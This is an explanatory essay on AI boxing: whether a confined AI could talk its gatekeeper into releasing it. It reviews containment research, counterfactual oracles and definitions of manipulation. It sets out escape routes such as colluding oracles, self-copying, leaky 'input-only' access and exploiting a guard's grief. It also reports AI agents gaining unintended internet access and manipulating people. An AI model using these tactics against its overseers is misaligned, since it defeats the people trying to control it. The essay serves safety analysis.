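# Could an AI Talk Its Way Out of a Box by Ordinary Persuasion and Strategy?

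## The boxed AI and its human gatekeeper

An AI box isolates an artificial intelligence so that it can affect the world only through a narrow, monitored channel, usually text. Some researchers call this AI containment or confinement. If nobody can yet tell whether a powerful system will behave well, its builders can run it on a sealed machine, ask it questions, read the answers, and decide later whether to trust it with more. The person who talks to the boxed AI and has the power to release it is called the gatekeeper, or guard.

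Removing the network connection stops an AI from sending data, but not from arguing with the person who can let it out. To persuade that person, the AI might need only the strong arguments, attractive offers, occasional lies, and sense of timing that a very good advocate and planner already has. Discussions of this danger sometimes imagine something more exotic, such as a machine that studies its guard's psyche and finds the one sentence that breaks it. Whether ordinary persuasion and planning would be enough depends a good deal on the details of the box.

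### What passes in and out

The simplest box is a computer with a screen, a keyboard and no network connection. But the box need not be physical. An essay published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, treats it as a metaphor for a set of protocols that limit how the AI can interact with the world. These protocols can restrict both what reaches the AI and what it sends out.

Builders can limit the information they give the AI. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) suggests withholding personal information about the researchers, along with books on psychology, negotiation and salesmanship. The paper acknowledges that an AI meant to learn what people value needs to know about their preferences, and that the same knowledge helps it persuade them. The advice comes too late for the language models of 2026, since their makers train them on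 vast collections of human writing.

The output channel can carry anything from free conversation to a single yes or no. Real machines also leak information unintentionally. An AI might vary its computation so that its power consumption encodes a message, or hide text inside an image. Those are engineering problems, and we can assume they are solved when asking about persuasion. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) suppose a perfect box, which lets the AI affect the world only through its answers, and observe that the AI can still use those answers to influence what happens outside.

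Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who turned the scenario into a role-playing game in 2002, gave his imaginary box one gatekeeper, who alone had the power and the official right to release the AI. He deliberately left out a messier case, in which security is so lax that the AI escapes by persuading a night janitor who has a cellphone but no authority to release anything. A real laboratory employs many people in the janitor's position, and any of them becomes a gatekeeper in practice once the AI can get a message to them.

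An off switch helps only if someone is willing to use it. *Superintelligence 13*, part of an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), quotes a reviewer, Brian Clegg, who wanted more thought given to manual ways of pulling the plug, up to shutting down the power station that feeds the machine. Cutting the power would work, but a guard whom the AI has won over would see no reason to do it.

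### Why anyone talks to it

The safest possible box holds an AI that communicates with nobody, but such an AI is useless. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) make this point in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* with the extreme case of an AI inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Isolating the AI completely means giving up the enormous benefits it was built to provide. So the usual proposal is an "oracle", a boxed AI that only answers questions. The Alignment Forum's reference page *AI Boxing (Containment)* lists the oracle among the forms of boxing and adds that even showing its text to humans carries some risk.

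An AI's answer can be risky because a useful answer changes what somebody does. Armstrong and O'Rourke built a toy market that shows this. A small neural network, the oracle, predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies, and investors and customers react to the predictions it publishes. Each company earns 70% of what it would have earned anyway, plus 60% of what the oracle predicted. If a company would have made 6 with no prediction published, and the oracle predicts 6, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The forecast raised the company's profit even though the network wasn't trying to influence anyone. An AI that was trying to influence people would already have this effect to work with.

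Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted to keep the answers and remove the motive to manipulate. If the machine is shut down before anyone reads its output, they note, it is safe but "totally useless", because it also has no reason to answer well. Their repair, which they call the counterfactual oracle, works like this:

1. The oracle writes its answer. With some small probability a hidden "erasure" then occurs, and no human ever sees that answer.
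2. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the real outcome, compares it with the answer, and pays the oracle a reward for accuracy.
3. In every other case the oracle is switched off with a reward of zero, and only then do people read what it wrote.

The reward is R = I·S(F, o), where I is 1 if an erasure happened and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a scoring rule whose average score is highest when o is the oracle's honest expectation of F. The oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by making the answer persuasive.

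This clever design has three limitations. People can ask only questions whose answers a machine can later mark right or wrong, the marking system itself has to resist tampering, and the answers describe a world in which nobody saw them. In the toy market, the oracle learned to predict profits almost perfectly for the case where nobody read its forecasts, but it stayed wrong about the profits that companies actually made once the forecasts were public.

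Their other design restricts the oracle to a short list of permitted answers. If the builders are confident that no five-bit message can do harm, the oracle may choose among 32 answers. A question with 1,024 possible answers needs ten bits. The builders could ask two oracles for five bits each, but the oracles could then collude, each giving half of a message that is dangerous only when someone combines the halves.

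Neither design allows a conversation, which is most of what people want from a very capable machine. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, judged that multiple-choice output would stop an AI from talking its way out, but would also make the AI much less useful and the system much harder to develop and study. They expected competitive projects to refuse such restrictive measures. This seems right, so the boxes people are willing to use will mostly let the AI talk.

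### What counts as release

Release comes in degrees. It is better understood as any grant of access that lets the AI act outside the box than as the single dramatic moment that "escape" suggests.

The largest concession is full freedom, where the gatekeeper decides that the AI may do as it likes. Yudkowsky counts only this as a win for the AI in his games, and the gatekeeper must grant it voluntarily, not be tricked into typing the right words. But his rules also name lesser concessions that a real AI could use to escape, such as "input-only" access to the internet. The label is misleading, because a computer has to send a request to fetch a page, and that request is a message to the outside world. A gatekeeper who means only to let the AI read therefore also lets it send some information out.

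An AI is software, so it can also escape by having a copy of itself run on another machine while the original stays in the box. The gatekeeper could still guard the original or switch it off, but neither would stop the copy.

The AI can also act through a person without ever leaving the box. In Yudkowsky's example, a gatekeeper accepts a complex blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device, a machine that builds things at molecular scale. Anyone who builds from the blueprint is acting for the AI outside the box. Much smaller steps can also release an AI, and Babcock and colleagues warn that these can look harmless or unrelated, especially to non-experts who do not see what plugging something in might mean.

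These lesser degrees make the guard's job harder. Many people feel sure that they would never agree to free a dangerous AI, and many of them may be right. It is harder to be sure of never accepting a useful design, running a suggested program or fetching a requested file, because the guard is there to get useful things from the AI.

### The assumption underneath

The question matters only if the AI has goals that its keepers do not share and would gain by getting out. An AI with no use for freedom will not argue for it, however eloquent it is, and if the AI's goals matched those of its keepers, its release would not be a disaster.

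Armstrong and O'Rourke build the assumption into their mathematical model. Their oracle can choose among ordinary outputs o₁, o₂, … oₙ and one special output e, which eventually leads to its release. Release brings the highest possible reward, so any intelligent oracle picks e. They chose this pessimistic picture deliberately, reasoning that a method that is safe in the worst case is also safe in milder ones. This is a sensible way to design an oracle, but it provides no evidence about persuasion, because the model assumes that a winning message exists, and the dispute is over whether an AI could find one using ordinary skill.

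The argument that an AI would want to leave its box is that leaving could serve its other goals, even if it hates no one and has no grand ambition. Babcock and colleagues imagine a system trained only to get high scores in the video game *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have already found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game and set the score to its maximum. A capable system could do the same, then discover that running code on the host computer allows a higher score still. It could end up on a server from which it might see the internet, having learned that breaking out raises its score. The researchers infer that many test systems, though not every possible one, would probably want to pass their tests (even tests for a property they lack), take control of the test environment, and influence any world they suspect lies beyond it, for instance by copying themselves to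 other computers.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly, whom *Superintelligence 13* also quotes, thinks it highly improbable that AIs would come to lock their makers out. He expects engineers to keep correcting AIs' mistakes as they do those of other machines. If he is right, the gatekeeper's job is easy. The rest of the argument is about whether an AI could talk its way out if it wanted to.

### How the guard became the weak point

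The worry that an AI could talk its way out of confinement predates AIs that could hold a decent conversation. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could keep superhuman machines under rules or physical confinement and use their results safely. Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, replied in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that "confinement is intrinsically impractical", because a machine that thought vastly faster than the people confining it would eventually give them "helpful advice" that incidentally set it free. He was also sceptical of built-in rules, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able, and competition would favour the more dangerous models.

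Yudkowsky shifted attention from the advice to the person receiving it. His 2002 page opens with a dialogue in which a sceptic proposes sealed hardware with one communications channel, and is told that the security of the box doesn't matter because "Humans are not secure." The sceptic insists that he can always just say no. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI himself, over text chat, against people who felt the same way. He was defending a very strong claim, that a mind far beyond ours "can probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". Taking over a mind is much more than persuading someone, and people have confused the two ever since.

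In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers imagined a "leakproof" virtual world for AIs, from which nothing could get out. He concluded that such a world would be impossible, or at least pointless, because merely watching it lets information out. He suggested that an AI might win access by ordinary persuasion, such as telling people about the diseases it would cure and the lives it would save. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined oracles, which are AIs that only answer questions, and found that even these would be hard to control.

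Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought these ideas to a wide audience in 2014. He treats boxing as one of several ways to limit what an AI can do, and does not expect it to hold forever. In a passage quoted in Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, he writes that "human beings are not secure systems", least of all against a superintelligent "schemer and persuader".

By 2016 the point had become standard in technical writing on containment. Alfonseca and colleagues made a different argument against boxing, proving that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it will harm people. Because the proof is about checking all programs, it has no bearing on how a particular guard would fare in a particular conversation. In 2016 Babcock and colleagues advised against two-way conversations with an untrusted AI that is past some level of intelligence.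 A year later they were more hopeful, noting that only a handful of people need to deal with the AI directly, so a laboratory can screen and train them carefully. But they admitted that these people might face extremely clever trickery.

The 2017 paper also reproduces a list from Bostrom's book that is useful here, a list of six "cognitive superpowers" that an AI might have:

- intelligence amplification, meaning the improvement of its own or others' thinking
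- strategizing, which covers planning, forecasting and setting priorities in pursuit of distant goals
- social manipulation, which covers modelling people, manipulating them, and rhetoric
- hacking
- technology research
- economic productivity

Strategizing and social manipulation are separate entries in the list of powers, and an AI could be strong in one and weak in the other. Babcock and colleagues match the powers to ways out of a box. They pair strategizing with hacking for a planned technical break-out, and they match social manipulation to escape through the staff. They add that an AI's other powers could help with that manipulation by supplying compelling offers or threats. They do not expressly pair strategizing with social manipulation, although Bostrom's own phrase does.

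*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary, explains that Bostrom calls a power "super" only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of global civilization. He was asking what it would take to seize control of the world, whereas a boxed AI has to persuade only one gatekeeper, or at most a few.

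## Ordinary persuasion, targeted manipulation and mind control told apart

Bostrom's list puts rhetoric and the manipulation of people under one heading, social manipulation. But influence can take the form of a sound argument, a bribe, a lie, an appeal timed to reach someone in mourning, or a sentence that overrides a person's will. Some of these are common, while the last may not exist. A guard needs to distinguish between them because a defence against one can be useless against another.

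### Four kinds of influence

These definitions sort influence by how it works. They leave aside how often it succeeds and how wrong it is.

- Rational persuasion gives the listener reasons that she can inspect and reject. The speaker believes the reasons and does not hide facts that would change her decision.
- Ordinary persuasion is wider. It includes rational persuasion and adds the other tools of advocates, salespeople and negotiators, such as bargaining, appeals to emotion, one-sided selections of the truth, and lies. It does not exploit a profile of the listener's weaknesses.
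- Targeted manipulation works by finding and exploiting the weaknesses of a particular person or type of person.
- A cognitive exploit is a hypothetical input that would take over a person's thinking. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, compares it to the way a software exploit hijacks a program.

A rough way to tell ordinary persuasion, targeted manipulation and mind control apart is to reword the message or give it to a different listener. A good argument still works in other words and on other competent people, and so does a good lie until somebody checks it. A message built around one guard's weakness still works when reworded, but loses its force on a guard who lacks that weakness. A cognitive exploit would probably fail if a few words changed, because its effect doesn't come from its meaning.

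Influence becomes targeted manipulation when it uses knowledge of the listener to exploit a weakness, something that makes the listener decide worse by his own standards. Knowing that a seller needs a quick sale isn't enough, because that is knowledge of his interests. But a negotiator who telephones late in the evening because he has learnt that the seller drinks is exploiting a weakness.

Writers on AI use the word "persuasion" in conflicting ways. Felix Simon, an Oxford academic who studies AI's effects on society, uses it narrowly. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), he takes persuasion to mean giving people reasons they can inspect, and manipulation to mean deceiving them. He points to El-Sayed and colleagues (2024), who separate rational persuasion from manipulation in AI. Linch uses "persuasion" for almost any skilled social influence, including lies,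 emotional manipulation, misleading selections of true facts, and attempts to change what people think others will do. Linch excludes only crude threats and plain payments. So an AI that lies to its guard is persuading in Linch's sense and manipulating in Simon's.

"Ordinary persuasion" falls between the two. It includes lies because the question is how much skill an escape would take, and a competent con artist can lie to a stranger without knowing much about him. Calling a lie ordinary doesn't mean approving of it.

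### What philosophers mean by manipulation

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to do X when she plans to do Y. Irving has run out of reasons and will not use force, but he can still charm her, exaggerate the advantages of X, make her feel guilty, nag her, or make her doubt her own judgement. People commonly call all of these manipulation. Noggle and Todd, in *Manipulation* (2013), both separate manipulation from coercion and from rational persuasion, and the dispute is about the many forms of influence between those two.

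One proposal defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason altogether, as people imagine hypnosis and subliminal advertising do. Noggle thinks the popular picture of those techniques is wildly exaggerated. He also objects that the definition is too strict, since none of Irving's tactics completely bypasses Tonya's reasoning. The definition does fit a cognitive exploit. It also fits what Noggle calls "global manipulation", an imagined case from debates about free will in which someone reprograms most of a person's mental states, for instance by directly engineering the brain.

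Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), whom the entry quotes, use a less demanding definition: "manipulation is hidden influence", which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This covers misdirection and much deception, but not nagging and guilt trips, which are hard to miss. Radim Belohrad offers a variant on which the manipulator hides his real intentions, but this also leaves out nagging, since a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing. A boxed AI could be in the same position, because its keepers already suspect that it wants to get out. Under either definition, it could openly plead and pester all day without manipulating anyone.

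Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery. Noggle suggested in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. The result might be a false belief, guilt over nothing, or too much attention to something that hardly matters. Claudia Mills wrote that a manipulator offers bad reasons "disguised as good", knowing they are bad. Jason Hanna thinks the reasons need only be bad, whether or not the manipulator knows it. An AI that sincerely believes a flawed argument for its own release may therefore be manipulating the guard on Hanna's view, but not on Mills's.

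Emotional blackmail can work on someone who sees exactly what is going on, so trickery does not explain it. This has led some philosophers to describe manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a patient who remains unconvinced that he needs a drug but takes it because refusing would upset his doctor. Most who write about pressure accept that manipulation takes other forms too. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition, for example, covers both deception and playing on a supposed weakness of the target, the second of which is very close to targeted manipulation.

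In a 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen gives up on a strict definition of manipulation. He lists features that an influence can have to varying degrees, such as exploiting vulnerabilities and being hard to see through, and draws no sharp boundary between manipulation and other kinds of influence. Michael Klenk's 2022 proposal may suit AI better. Klenk thinks a manipulator is negligent because he influences people without caring whether his method shows them a real reason to do what he wants. A system trained only to win agreement could fit that description without intending to deceive anyone.

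### Whether a plain lie is manipulation

Suppose the AI tells its guard a simple lie, without pressuring him or knowing his weaknesses. Robert Goodin argued in 1980 that manipulation is inherently deceptive, and by his test the lie is manipulation if it also goes against what the guard would want. Rudinow would also count it as manipulation, as would those who treat deception as a special case of trickery. Susser and his co-authors would usually have to agree, because a successful lie is hidden from the person it works on.

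By contrast, Patricia Greenspan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says manipulation has "a foot in both" coercion and deception without fitting squarely into either. If so, a lie told without pressure would be deception but not manipulation. Another approach, which Noggle traces to Sapir Handelman, places manipulation between rational persuasion, outright lying and coercion. An outright lie would then be at most a borderline case of manipulation.

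Lying can be distinguished from impairing a guard's judgement because a liar can leave the guard's reasoning intact and only supply a false premise. The guard might have decided well had the statement been true. But the liar has still controlled the guard's decision by controlling what he believes. Both points seem right, but the first is more useful to someone designing a box, because checking facts protects a guard from lies and does much less for one whose judgement the AI has impaired.

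### How strong influence could become

The kinds of influence describe methods. A separate scale, running from weak persuasion to complete control, describes results:

| Level | What the persuader can do | Is it ordinary persuasion? |
|---|---|---|
| Subhuman | Persuades less well than a friend or a reasonably good salesperson | Yes |
| Ordinary human | Matches the best salesperson at a local car dealership | Yes |
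| Charismatic leader | Matches the most persuasive people in history, and can give listeners entirely new goals | Yes, at the limit of what humans have done |
| Charismatic leader, multiplied | Does the same with a great many people at once, choosing what suits each | Partly |
| Hypnotic | Makes people do some things they would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible | No |
| Arbitrary behavioural control | Makes people do anything their bodies are capable of | No |

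We can't tell from a level on this scale which method produced the result. Rasputin reached the level of a charismatic leader, but much of his influence over the Russian tsar and tsarina came from their belief that he could heal their haemophiliac son, which is closer to targeted manipulation than to oratory. The multiplied level can also involve either method. An AI that talks to ten thousand people and offers each person the argument most relevant to them is still using ordinary persuasion, but if it looks for each person's weak point, it is using targeted manipulation.

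Linch divides human ability into the median person, the median professional, and the best in the world, and calls an AI superhuman if it is meaningfully better than the best on several important dimensions. An AI could meet that standard by being a better diplomat than any human, without hypnosis or other cognitive exploits.

Mind control, at the top of the scale, is speculative. Researchers can build innocuous-looking inputs that make an artificial neural network produce a chosen output, and a human brain might have similar flaws. But these researchers usually know the network's internal numbers, whereas a boxed AI sees only what its guard types. Hypnosis is also weak evidence for mind control. It seems to need a suggestible and willing subject, and it is usually thought unable to make people do just anything. The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that no intelligence could find ten words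 that would make him kill himself. He may well be right, but an AI might still persuade a guard with a good offer.

### Four guards

Imagine four guards, each of whom ends up granting some form of release.

The first guard reads the AI's proposal for a new drug, which has to be made in an outside laboratory. The drug does cure the disease, and the AI sets out the evidence for it. The AI also admits that this would give it influence beyond the box. The guard checks what she can, finds no mistake and sends the instructions out. This is rational persuasion and, on every account above, not manipulation, because the AI has hidden nothing, tricked nobody and applied no pressure. It has still obtained a release, since people outside are now carrying out its instructions.

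Two changes would make her case less clear. If the AI concealed a wish to use the laboratory for something else, the same true argument would count as manipulative under Belohrad's test of hidden intentions. And if she didn't understand the chemistry, she couldn't judge the AI's reasons and would be relying on its word, however much evidence it supplied.

The AI tells the second guard only the facts that favour its case. Every sentence is true, so a reviewer who checks each one will find nothing wrong. Lawyers argue this way too, but in court an opponent supplies the facts they leave out, and a guard alone with an AI has no such opponent. On the trickery account this looks like manipulation, because it gives the guard a false overall picture and directs his attention to the wrong place. It also looks like manipulation on the hidden-influence account if he doesn't know that anything is missing,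 but less clearly so if he knows he is hearing one side. Either way it is ordinary persuasion, since the same selection of facts would work on most guards.

The third guard has a seriously ill child. The AI has found this out and appeals to his grief. This is targeted manipulation because the AI picks the subject and the moment knowing that grief will keep him from weighing the danger to everyone else. An appeal to emotion is not manipulative merely because the emotion is strong. If the AI really could help the child, it would be strange to call it manipulation simply to tell him so, since his hope would be reasonable and the fact would matter to his decision. A manipulative appeal and a legitimate one might produce almost identical transcripts.

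Babcock and colleagues advise withholding personal information about researchers. This would help this guard, because an AI without information about his family cannot target his grief, but it would not help the guard in the true-cure case.

The fourth guard reads a string of words that means nothing to him, and obeys. This is a cognitive exploit, and it meets even the strictest definition of manipulation because his reasoning plays no part. Sceptics usually have this case in mind when they call the whole worry far-fetched. But even if nothing like it can ever happen, the other three cases are no less plausible.

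### Why the line matters in practice

Suppose a company asks reviewers to read every conversation with a boxed AI and stop any in which it manipulates the guard through lies, pressure or appeals to personal weakness. They would probably stop the AI that was exploiting the grieving father, and might catch the one that left out half the facts. They would allow the conversation about the cure, because it contains no manipulation. A rule against manipulation limits how an AI may ask for release, but an AI with a strong enough case can ask without breaking the rule.

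The leading companies' safety documents have a similar gap, though they weren't written about boxed AIs. Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which it uses to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. The latest version listed in late July was 3.1, from April 2026. Under that version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the level if its manipulative abilities let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. Google calls the level exploratory and says the research behind it is at an early stage.

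Google classes harmful manipulation as a misuse risk, in which a hostile person uses the model to sway other people. A boxed AI would instead be pursuing its own aim, and the person it sways may be a Google employee. For misuse risks, Google requires safeguards on a model's use only when it releases the model to outsiders, and it considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by insiders. Those precautions are sensible against dishonest employees, but an honest employee whom the AI had persuaded would still pass a background check.

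A separate part of Google's framework covers models that might act against their makers. Its threshold depends on whether a model understands its situation and has enough "stealth", which Google defines as the ability to get around basic oversight. An AI that openly persuaded people to release it would not need much stealth. Google's assessments at this level cover risky internal uses and the model's own inclinations, so its staff could consider open persuasion, but the definition does not require them to.

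How a company tests for manipulation also affects what it will notice. Google DeepMind (2026) described experiments that measure efficacy (how well a model's influence works) and propensity (how readily the model resorts to manipulation). The researchers record people's attitudes, assign some to talk to a model that may or may not have explicit instructions to steer them, then measure their attitudes and behaviour again. An honest argument that changes many minds could register on a measure of efficacy but would score zero on a count of manipulative tactics.

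OpenAI has moved persuasion out of its main safety framework. The framework's first version, a beta, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that it would instead handle persuasion through limits on political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. To qualify for tracking, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to have stopped treating persuasion as a core risk.

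OpenAI's 2025 framework lists "undermining safeguards" and "autonomous replication" among the subjects the company wanted to study further. An AI that talked its way out might come under either, depending on what it did next. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two developments prompted that decision, one model's growing hacking ability and another model's break-in at an outside company, and neither had to do with persuasion.

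OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five values as the new structure. Of these, honesty and human agency bear most directly on persuasion. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of, and supporting agency as strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. The AI that described the true cure was honest and supported human agency in these senses.

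*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a new section of the Model Spec that requires models to support oversight, correction and attempts to shut them down. The section also asks models to flag disagreements with people's decisions. A model could therefore properly tell its guard that it thinks its confinement is a mistake. It is hard to say when stating a disagreement becomes campaigning for release. One possible test comes from an earlier announcement, in which OpenAI said models should avoid "steering users with an agenda". That rule concerns the speaker's aim, so it could apply even to a campaign made up entirely of true statements.

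Even a perfectly worded rule like this works only if the model has learnt to follow it, and the people overseeing a boxed AI cannot yet be sure that it has.

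## The argument from ordinary skill to release

If a boxed AI's keepers can't be sure that it will obey a rule against campaigning for release, they need to know how well such a campaign might go. The case for worrying has five premises, and none of them mentions hypnosis or psychological profiles:

1. The AI can talk to someone who is able to release it.
2. It wants release, if only because release would help it get something else.
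3. Persuasion as good as a skilled human's, or slightly better, moves some guards in some circumstances.
4. Planning over a long time raises the chance of success.
5. Release is hard to undo and could be very harmful.

If all five are true, a boxed AI poses a real risk even without any special technique for controlling minds.

Any box that allows conversation gives the AI someone to talk to, but it is less clear whether the AI would want release. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI far more capable than people would very likely pursue goals, and the wrong ones. That argument concerns superintelligence, but less capable systems have already sought access that nobody meant them to have. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) recounts that AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet in May 2026, and that over the summer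 groups of agents worked together to gain resources and internet access. In July, during a similar incident at Anthropic, an AI manipulated people as part of its attack. These agents had tools that a boxed AI lacks, and they may have wanted access only to finish a task, but a boxed AI could seek release for the same reason.

The premise about persuasion is modest. *AI Boxing (Containment)* describes role-playing games in which people playing the AI talked human guards into releasing them, so at least some guards give way in at least one artificial setting. The premise about harm is weakest for small concessions, because a guard who opens a network connection can close it again, although the AI may have copied itself elsewhere by then.

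### A weak conclusion and a strong one

People draw either a weak conclusion from premises like these, that release is likely enough to worry about, or a strong one, that it is nearly certain.

A little arithmetic shows how far apart they are. Let *a* be the probability that the AI can reach someone able to release it, *m* the probability that it then wants release, and *s* the probability that it then succeeds. The probability that it talks its way out is

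p = a × m × s.

Suppose, for illustration, that the AI certainly has someone to talk to, has a one in five chance of wanting release, and would succeed one time in twenty. Then p = 1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. A laboratory could ignore that risk if the worst outcome were a few lost hours of work, but not if it were a lasting catastrophe. The strong conclusion requires much higher probabilities. A product of probabilities is never larger than its smallest factor, so p can reach 0.99 only if each of the three is at least 0.99.

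| Premise | What the weak conclusion needs | What the strong conclusion needs |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A fair chance that the AI reaches someone able to release it | Near certainty |
| Motive | A fair chance that it wants release | Near certainty, unless the conclusion covers only AIs that want release |
| Persuasion | Some guards give way some of the time | Nearly every guard gives way in the end |
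| Planning | Helpful, but not essential | Essential, unless one conversation is nearly always enough |
| Harm | Essential, since a harmless release is no cause for worry | Not needed |

Both sides began with extreme claims. In the rules for his game, Yudkowsky removes the word "probably" from his claim that an AI can take over a human mind through text. The sceptic in his *AI-Box Experiments* dialogue says, "There is no chance I could be persuaded to let the AI out."

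To refute the strong conclusion, that release is nearly certain, a sceptic need only show that a fair number of guards would hold out. To refute the weak conclusion, that there is some chance of release, in the same way, he would have to show that practically all guards would hold out practically every time. Many disputes about boxing overlook this difference. The sceptic argues that no machine could control minds through a keyboard, the defender answers that somebody, somewhere, would slip up, and both may be right.

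### What leaders achieved with human skill

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* bases its case on people who gained enormous power with only human abilities. In the debate that led to the essay, a friend of the writer argued that there is something like an efficient market for power, in which society pushes back against anyone who tries to seize it and people adapt to new tricks in a way that software doesn't. The writer replies with the examples of Hitler, Lenin and Bonaparte. If they could take over a country, an AI could pick a promising person and help them do the same or, better, back several people at once.

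One answer is that even dictators had to work within limits that other people set. The essay replies that they could still order their subjects to build weapons and infrastructure, and that Stalin did get the atomic bomb. Another answer is that they were lucky. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his opening. But an AI could also fail for years and wait for an opening, while backing whichever of its people were making progress. The essay adds that Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before they carried them out, which would be odd if skill and intention had played no part. (It concedes that Bonaparte was more of an opportunist.)

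Taking over a nation is much harder than getting past a guard, so in that respect the essay proves more than the argument needs. But the leaders could speak to crowds and build parties over many years, and a boxed AI can do neither. The essay also covers only leaders who succeeded, and it says that most people with such ambitions fail. Its examples therefore show what human persuasion can achieve, but not how often. That supports the premise that skilled persuasion moves some people in some circumstances. It doesn't support the strong conclusion, although the essay comes close to asserting it by calling the idea that a superintelligence would struggle to gather vast numbers of followers "risible".

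The essay's evidence from present-day AI is that some people have developed delusions in long conversations with chatbots and begun acting on behalf of the chatbot's persona. Its writer grants that these people are probably more mentally ill than average, and a laboratory that screens its guards would hope to exclude them. One reader of the essay suggests a case more worrying for a laboratory, in which several talented people grow attached to a likeable but not especially clever AI and do things for it that it may not have asked for. Another reader doubts that superhuman persuasion will come soon, because evolution has been improving human persuasion for a very long time but never did much for human mathematical ability. This may be right, but the weak conclusion requires only roughly human-level persuasion.

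### How much the leaders owed to talk

Hitler is the obvious leader to test because so many people credited his rise to his speeches. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, counted 455 of his public appearances between March 1927, when Bavaria lifted its ban on his speaking, and the election of March 1933. They estimated total attendance at 4.5 million or more. His party's share of the vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to over 37% in July 1932.

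To see whether the speeches caused this, the researchers estimated how likely each area was to receive a visit, matched the areas Hitler visited with similar ones he didn't, and compared how the Nazi vote changed in each. They left out neighbouring areas because people there might have travelled to hear him. They found that the speeches had a negligible effect, except in the presidential runoff of April 1932, which followed a very short and one-sided campaign. Even then, according to IFLScience, he gained only one or two percentage points in the places where he held rallies. In a press release from the Hertie School, where Munzert worked, the researchers conclude that Hitler's charisma as a speaker mattered less than the conditions of the time.

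Control of the mass media, which a boxed AI would lack, mattered too. Selb and Munzert describe a 2015 study by Adena and colleagues, who found that areas with better radio reception gave the Nazis less support before the party took power, when broadcasts mostly favoured the government. The relationship reversed soon after the party took over the stations.

This is good evidence against treating Hitler's oratory as a superpower, but it is weaker evidence about whether guards can be persuaded. Comparing one area with another can't detect an effect that reached the whole country equally. And a speech to a crowd is very different from a long conversation in which one person raises doubts and gets answers to them.

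The last step of Hitler's rise did depend on private persuasion. President Hindenburg refused to make him chancellor in 1932 but gave in the following January, after the former chancellor Franz von Papen and a few others had lobbied him. The political crisis made this possible, so the sceptics are right that circumstances mattered. But within that crisis, a few people persuaded the one man who could refuse, and others did most of the persuading on Hitler's behalf.

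Sceptics also say that, beyond a fairly low level of skill, success in sales depends mostly on finding the right customers and making many attempts. If so, great eloquence matters less than people imagine. But a patient planner would also look for the right person and keep trying, so this point helps the argument at least as much as it hurts it, provided the boxed AI can meet more than one person or try more than once.

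Sceptics also point out that much human influence rests on an exchange of favours, and a boxed AI has no salary or promotion to offer. But it can offer answers, which are the reason people built it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that it will mostly be in people's interest to believe what a capable AI tells them, so the usual picture of a salesman working on a reluctant customer is misleading. People may not notice the one occasion when believing the AI is against their interest.

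### Linch's case for concern

Linch argues from what AI can do now and might soon do, without appealing to dictators. Linch claims that AI persuasion is already well within the human range, could go far beyond the best humans, and is reasonably likely to do so in the near future. Linch adds that many of the earliest and most probable routes to an AI takeover depend on persuasion, and that it could be catastrophic even without a takeover, for example by leaving people with false beliefs just when they most need to understand AI. Linch concludes that people should do much more to counter it.

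None of these steps requires a cognitive exploit. Linch's examples are AIs substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) estimates that the AIs of mid-2026 are between expert and best-in-the-world at persuasion in laboratory tests, but only between the median person and the median professional in real settings. Linch adds that their level is surprisingly hard to know. One reason for the lower estimate is that industries built on persuasion have adopted AI at about the normal rate for office work. If AI were already as good as a professional at much of their work, they would probably have rushed to adopt it, as software companies did.

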